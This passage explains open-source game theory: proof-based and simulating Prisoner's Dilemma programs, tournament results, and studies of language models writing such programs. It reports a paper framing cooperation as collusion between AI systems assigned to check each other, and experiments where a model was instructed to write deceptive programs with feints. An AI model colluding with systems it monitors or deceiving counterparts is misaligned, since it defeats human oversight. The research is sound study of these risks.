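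Filan also noted that complexity is more of a problem for proofs than for simulations. Suppose a program cooperates only if it finds that a strategic player designed its opponent. A simulating opponent can just run this check, but a proof-based one has to prove what the result will be.

However, running a proof-based program can take a long time. The ε-grounded FairBot has to run DUPOC(k)'s whole proof search to simulate it. If that search would take years, a simulator with a one-second time limit that defects by default would time out and defect. DUPOC(k) would then have no valid proof that the simulator cooperates, so it would defect too. The compatibility theorem assumes that the simulator has enough time to finish the search.

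Cooper and colleagues proved a folk theorem for larger groups of programs that use simulation with shared randomness, but nobody has published a matching theorem for proof-based programs. Oesterheld told Filan he was "pretty sure" one holds, probably for programs that combine proofs with ε-grounded simulation.

### A more direct way to exploit CooperateBot

PrudentBot checks how its opponent treats DefectBot. Oesterheld called this approach "hacky" in the same interview, because the real question is whether the opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot itself defected. He and Filan discussed a proof-based program that checks this directly. It first looks for a proof that if it defects, the opponent cooperates. If it finds one, it defects. Otherwise, it could follow CIMCIC's rule.

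This program defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with an exact copy of itself. Oesterheld thought it might "just work", but then worried that it would run into the limits on what PA can prove.

It does run into them against FairBot. Suppose PA proved that the new program cooperates with FairBot:

1. FairBot would then cooperate, and PA could prove that too.
2. A proof that FairBot cooperates is also a proof that it cooperates if the new program defects.
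3. The new program would find this proof and defect, so PA would have proved something false.

If PA is sound, FairBot therefore finds no proof that the new program cooperates, and both defect. This agrees with a theorem by Barasz and colleagues that a modal agent that checks only for proofs about its own match can't both cooperate with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot.

The new program does, however, cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot. Because the ε-grounded FairBot copies the new program's move, a proof that it cooperates if the new program defects would also prove that the new program cooperates. But the new program would defect if it found that proof, which would make the conclusion false. If PA is sound, then, no such proof exists, and the new program goes on to apply CIMCIC's rule. A program can therefore be compatible with simulation but not with FairBot.

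The question is harder to ask by simulation. Filan pointed out that the simulator would have to run its opponent against a version of the simulator that defects, and that it isn't clear which program that is.

### The code that players read and the code that runs

Both methods assume that the source code a program reads is its opponent's actual code. In Critch and colleagues' formal setup, every program carries a valid copy of its own source code, and the game passes that copy to the opponent.

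If a player could hand over FairBot's code but run DefectBot, all four programs in the compatibility theorem would cooperate and get 0. FairBot, CIMCIC and PrudentBot would find valid proofs about the wrong program, and the ε-grounded FairBot would simulate the wrong program. Calling these programs unexploitable therefore assumes that the opponent shows its real code.

Barasz and colleagues called the "perfectly reliable exchange of source code" the most artificial part of their setup. They answered "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They thought governments and corporations might resemble their programs more than individual people do, but didn't consider that application straightforward either.

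Oesterheld told Filan that he expects players usually won't see an opponent's full source code, partly because it may contain secrets. Trading programs, for example, compete in a nearly zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so their owners don't want to reveal how they work. In other cases, players have partial information about an opponent. A country's laws and constitution partly show how its government will act, and a player might know the instructions someone gave a language model but be unable to learn much from the model's weights.

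### Choosing between cooperative outcomes

The compatibility theorem also relies on all four programs aiming for the same outcome. In a game with several good outcomes, players can agree that they should cooperate but disagree about which outcome to aim for.

Suppose two players can each choose plan X, plan Y or no deal. If both choose X, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 2. If both choose Y, the payoffs are reversed. Otherwise, each gets 1. Player 1 submits a program that chooses X if it proves that the opponent will, and otherwise chooses no deal. Player 2 submits the same kind of program for Y. Neither program ever chooses the other's plan, so neither finds the proof it needs, and both players get 1.

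Simulation does only somewhat better. Suppose both players submit programs that copy their opponent, but player 1's program opens with X and player 2's opens with Y. With a small ε, each program ends up choosing X about half the time, independently of the other. So the choices match in about half the games, and each player averages about 2, no more than they would get by accepting the other's plan.

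Barasz and colleagues recognised this problem. They wrote that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining game, but that these programs don't provide a way to resolve it. They expected resolving it to be harder with more players, such as when three programs receive a fixed prize only if a majority agrees on how to divide it.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same problem once programs can randomise, because an equilibrium can also give the players unequal payoffs, such as 1.5 and 3.5. The player who earns 3.5 would prefer this equilibrium to one in which both earn 3.

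Filan observed that the more equilibria there are, the less likely players are to settle on the same one. Oesterheld suggested that agreeing may be easier when the possible payoffs form a continuous range, as they do with shared randomness, than when there are only a few separate points. He also thought that showing programs less about each other might leave fewer equilibria. In his work on similarity-based cooperation, each program learns only how similar its opponent is to itself, and under some conditions only good equilibria remain.

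## What such programs have done when run

People have run programs that read each other's code mainly in online tournaments, where entrants didn't know what the others would submit and many entries were very simple. In more recent studies, researchers have had language models write the programs and calculated which kinds would spread through a population.

### The 2013 tournament

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on the forum LessWrong. The 21 entries were written in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. Each program played every other program once and had ten seconds to read the opponent's code and choose an action. Each program scored 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 3 and the other scored 0. A program that crashed or ran out of time was scored as if it had cooperated, but its opponent was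 scored as if the program had defected.

In the tournament that Mennen (2013) reported in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the three highest-scoring programs all ignored the opponent's code and chose their moves at random. The winning program, by Margaret Sy, defected 80% of the time, and the programs in second and third place each defected half the time.

Much of this was luck. Three people had entered CooperateBots, which behave identically, yet the bots scored 24, 26 and 28. When an entrant called selbram reran the whole tournament 100 times, the order changed.

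| Entrant | What the program did | Original score | Mean of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with CooperateBot, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | Simulated the opponent, with an extra check on how the opponent simulates | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | Simulated the opponent and looked for signs of altered code | 34 | 34.37 |
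| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Tossed a coin | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | Tossed a coin | 38 | 32.03 |
| nshepperd | Simulated the opponent, but often crashed | 25 | 26.55 |
| Three CooperateBots | Always cooperated | 24, 28, 26 | about 26.1 each |
| SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot | Searched the opponent's code for certain words | 20 | 24.24 |

Even in the reruns, the two best programs did well mainly by defecting. In the original tournament, selbram's program defected in all 20 of its matches. It earned 1 point per match and 2 more for each of the seven opponents that cooperated with it, for a total of 34. According to a comment on the results, five of those seven would also have cooperated with DefectBot. Nobody entered a DefectBot, but one would probably have scored about as well.

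selbram hadn't intended to defect every time. The program was a version of MimicBot, the entrants' name for the ε-grounded FairBot and similar simulators. The extra check was meant to make it defect against CooperateBots, random programs and others that didn't simulate their opponents in a meaningful way. selbram had expected many more MimicBots, and mutual cooperation with them.

Other entrants also misjudged the field. One entrant who submitted a CooperateBot had first tested it against the strategies being discussed on the forum. It did well because many of those strategies cooperated with any program that cooperated with CooperateBot. Another entrant, nshepperd, had planned a program like PrudentBot but dropped the check that makes PrudentBot defect against CooperateBot, fearing it would provoke other programs to defect. Defecting against the three CooperateBots would have earned the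 program 3 more points.

### How the simulating programs failed

Random opponents were difficult to handle because a coin-tosser may cooperate in a simulation and then defect in the match. With these payoffs, copying the simulated move earns an average of 1.5 points against a coin-tosser, while defecting earns an average of 2. Several entrants wrote afterwards that they would have tested for randomness if they had expected so much of it.

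Quinn's program stalled, so simulating it twice took 18 seconds, well over the limit. A program by HonoreDB did this and ran out of time, so it got 0 points instead of the 1 it would have earned by defecting. The four longest entries avoided the problem by running a timer alongside the simulation.

nshepperd's program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran other code, which meant that it failed against other simulators. The simulated code ran in a slightly different environment from the real match, and nshepperd hadn't allowed for this.

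BloodyShrimp tried to exploit simulators directly. Some simulators, including the depth-limited programs, give the simulated opponent an altered copy of themselves instead of their exact code. BloodyShrimp's program recorded the length of the opponent's code and defected if the length changed during simulation. Apart from random programs, it mostly exploited opponents that used a simpler test. They ran it against a basic program such as CooperateBot and, because it cooperated there, cooperated with it in the match.

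This trick was one reason to cooperate with CooperateBots. BloodyShrimp's program gave up 3 points by cooperating with the three CooperateBots, more than the 2.71 points that separated it from first place in the reruns. But if it had defected against them, it would also have failed the test that won it points against other programs.

Searching the opponent's code for words worked badly. The last-placed program cooperated with selbram's program because its code contained the word "quine", and would also have cooperated with DefectBot because DefectBot's code contained none of the words it searched for. Oesterheld told Filan that such checks didn't really track the strategic situation. Filan thought they could still be better than nothing when a program has little time to analyse its opponent.

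### When a ranking rewards harm

Quinn's nine-second wait is a further problem with treating these results as evidence about the Prisoner's Dilemma. The wait could never raise Quinn's own score. It was meant to lower the opponent's score by a point, which helps in a tournament where only the final ranking counts. In the game itself, players have no reason to lower anyone else's payoff because they care only about their own.

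The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* proposes removing this motive by splitting the entrants at random into two groups. Each program plays only against programs in the other group and is ranked only against those in its own, so it can't change its rank by lowering an opponent's score. With 21 entrants split into groups of 10 and 11, there would be 110 matches instead of 210, so the tournament would yield less information.

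### Tournaments of the repeated game

Simulation did better in a 2014 tournament in which programs played each other for 100 rounds and could simulate their opponents before each move. Eleven programs entered, and the organiser ran the tournament 1,000 times, eliminating the weaker programs in stages each time. In 963 runs, the same three programs reached the final, cooperated with each other throughout and tied.

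All three simulated future rounds to see whether the opponent would punish a defection. They cooperated if it would and generally defected if it wouldn't. Every program knew when the match would end, which gives players a reason to defect in the last round, then in the round before it, and so on back to the start. By looking ahead, the programs could answer a planned defection before it happened. One of the joint winners also kept its simulations short so that opponents simulating it wouldn't run out of time.

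These programs could respond to the history of play as well as to each other's code, so their success doesn't show that simulation alone would produce cooperation in a single round. TatForTit, another simulator, won 32 of the remaining runs by defecting near the end of the match.

The prediction-market site Manifold later hosted tournaments for JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters, again playing the repeated game. The program that won the first tournament simulated its opponent's current move, and the opponent's moves over the next two turns if the winner defected twice. If the simulated opponent cooperated now and then defected twice, the winner played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected. To avoid an endless regress, it simulated the opponent playing against tit for tat instead of against the winner's own code.

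The organiser supplied a function for simulating opponents, but it differed slightly from the code that ran the real matches, so some opponents could detect when they were being simulated. One entrant exploited this with a program that shut down the entire tournament whenever it found itself in a simulation, which disqualified the program that had simulated it. The theory of simulation-based programs assumes that a simulation and a match look alike. The organiser's function did not meet this assumption, so the winner had built its own, which closely imitated a real match.

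Filan entered one of these tournaments and noticed another weakness in the rules too late to use it. Each person could submit three programs, and there was a betting market on the winner, so he could have submitted two programs that cooperated only with his third and bet on the third.

### Can language models tell what a program will do?

Large language models can read and write code, so they can play program games without human programmers. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

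The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 87.6% of the strategies. The researchers replaced the names of functions and variables with meaningless strings, in case the models were relying on labels such as "tit for tat", but o4-mini's accuracy fell only to 84.2%. Reasoning step by step helped the weaker models a great deal, raising Mistral Small's accuracy from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. The models did worse on strategies that use random numbers.

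All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores don't show what current models can do. The test is also easier than the problem programs face in a program game, because the strategies respond to the opponent's past moves and the opponent always makes the same move. Predicting what two programs will do when each depends on the other's code is a different task, and most of Critch and colleagues' audiences got it wrong for two copies of DUPOC(k).

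### Programs written by a language model

In their main experiments, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had one model, Kimi-K2, write programs for a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and for the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coins in their own colour or the opponent's. A player gains 1 point for collecting a coin of their own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one of those, so leaving the opponent's coins alone counts as cooperation.

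Each match-up lasted ten stages. At every stage, both sides wrote a new program after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results so far. When the programs played, each also received the opponent's current code. The researchers repeated each match-up ten times.

The model was instructed either to maximise its payoff, to maximise its payoff without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or to use deception where it helped. Another model, GPT-4o, then classified how each program responded to the opponent's previous program.

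The instructions clearly affected the programs' tactics. Programs written under the cooperative instruction mostly defended against the opponent's tactics, sometimes copied its logic and rarely tried to exploit it. Those written under the deceptive instruction tried to exploit the opponent most often, and were the only ones that regularly used feints (code designed to mislead the opponent). The purely self-interested programs mixed attack and defence.

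Deceptive programs did not score much more than their opponents in either game. They and the self-interested programs took only moderate advantage of the cooperative ones. In general, every type scored best when its opponent was cooperative.

Reading code seems to have played a small part in these outcomes. The researchers traced how each program used its opponent's code and found that this use peaked at the first stage, then fell sharply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat, which responds to past moves and can sustain cooperation over ten rounds without reading any code. The model still adapted to its opponent between stages, since GPT-4o classed only 9.9% of the later programs as developed independently.

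The clearest case of simulation that the researchers describe is a deceptive program that played the Coin Game. For each of its possible moves, it predicted the opponent's reply, then chose the move with the best resulting score. It predicted replies by assuming the opponent would make the move with the highest immediate score, not by running the opponent's program. The study did not use formal proofs.

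In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), Adrian Hutter studied reinforcement-learning agents that could see each other's policies and gradually adjusted their own according to the rewards they received. When each agent also took account of how the other was learning, the two reliably reached mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They had more trouble in the game of chicken, where each player prefers a different equilibrium.

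### Which programs would spread

A strategy may do well against one opponent and badly in a mixed population. Researchers study this with *replicator dynamics*, a model in which each type's share of the population grows or shrinks according to how its average payoff compares with the population's. If x is a type's share, the rule is

growth of x = x × (the type's average payoff − the population's average payoff).

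Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied this to their three types, which started with equal shares of the population. In the Coin Game, the self-interested type took over the whole population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative types and a population of deceptive types were both stable.

The researchers describe these stable populations as approximate program equilibria. In a program equilibrium, no other program would do better against the opponent's program. The analysis compares only the average results of three instructions given to one model, so a program that the model never wrote might still do better.

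The programs from earlier sections show more directly how reading code can change which strategies spread. Take a population of CooperateBots, DefectBots and FairBots with shares c, d and f. With the standard payoffs, their average payoffs are:

- CooperateBot: 3c + 3f
- DefectBot: 1 + 3c
- FairBot: 1 + 2c + 2f

FairBot earns more than DefectBot when there are more than half as many FairBots as CooperateBots (f > c/2). In a population that starts with 40% CooperateBots, 50% DefectBots and 10% FairBots, the DefectBots earn 2.2, the FairBots 2.0 and the CooperateBots 1.5, so at first the DefectBots spread fastest.

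But DefectBots do so by exploiting CooperateBots, whose share shrinks. FairBot always earns d more than CooperateBot, so the ratio of FairBots to CooperateBots keeps rising while any DefectBots remain. Once that ratio passes one half, FairBots earn more than DefectBots, and the DefectBots die out. Some CooperateBots survive, because without DefectBots they earn the same as FairBots.

If the programs had no information about their opponents, FairBot would have to treat all three types alike. DefectBot would then earn the most in every mixture that included a cooperating type, and it would take over the population.

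### Partial transparency

A program might learn something about its opponent without seeing its full code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* studies such cases because AI systems assigned to check each other's work might collude instead. The paper treats mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as collusion.

In this model, the players choose from a fixed, finite set of programs. Each program receives a *belief* instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. A *transparency map* determines which belief a program receives for each actual opponent. With full transparency, the belief assigns probability 1 to the program the opponent submitted. With no transparency, the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the ordinary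 Prisoner's Dilemma.

The definitions already imply a minimum amount of transparency for cooperation. Suppose that two programs cooperate with each other, and player 2 considers switching to DefectBot:

1. If DefectBot produces the same belief as player 2's current program, player 1's program receives the same input as before.
2. Player 1's program therefore still cooperates.
3. Player 2 now gets 4 instead of 3, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

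Mutual cooperation between two fixed programs can be an equilibrium only if each player has enough information to tell the opponent's program apart from DefectBot. Knowing only that the opponent belongs to a certain family of programs is not enough if DefectBot belongs to it too.

The outcome also depends on which programs the information separates. Suppose there are only three programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot and a conditional cooperator, which cooperates unless it has reason to believe its opponent is DefectBot. If the information identifies DefectBot but doesn't separate the other two, two conditional cooperators cooperate in equilibrium. If it identifies CooperateBot but doesn't separate the other two, no pair of these programs can sustain mutual cooperation. Both arrangements divide the programs into a group of one and a group of two, but only the first lets a player distinguish DefectBot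 from a conditional cooperator.

In the paper's experiments, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the amount that replicator dynamics selected. The first result alone would not show that a population would cooperate more, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium even with full transparency.

The experiments' results depend on which programs are in the set, since a population can't adopt a strategy that isn't available. The designer also sets how transparent the players are. Players who could choose how much to reveal might behave differently, for instance by hiding their code when they plan to defect.

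### Proof search on real programs

None of these tournaments or experiments shows programs cooperating because they searched for proofs about each other's code. In 2013, nshepperd's program adapted PrudentBot's idea, using simulations instead of proofs. Duclaux and colleagues worked out their programs' moves from theorems instead of running the searches. So although simulating programs have faced opponents that stall, crash them or detect them, these studies didn't test a proof-searching program against comparable difficulties. The results also don't show how large an opponent's code could be before a proof search became infeasible.

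A comment on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* suggested a tournament that would avoid most of the searching. Each entrant would submit a program with proofs of statements about it, and the organiser's software would check the proofs. Opponents could then rely on these statements without analysing the code.

The commenter saw that simple statements such as "this program always cooperates" would be easy to prove, but that conditional ones, such as "this program cooperates with any program that makes the same statement", would cause problems. If two entrants worded the statement differently, their programs might not recognise each other, which is much the same reason that CliqueBots fail. The commenter therefore thought that everyone would have to agree on the wording beforehand.

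Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots will cooperate even if their code is written differently. A tournament could give both programs a candidate proof that they will cooperate, so that they only have to check it. This would test whether two independently written programs can verify each other within a time limit, but not whether either could find the proof on its own.
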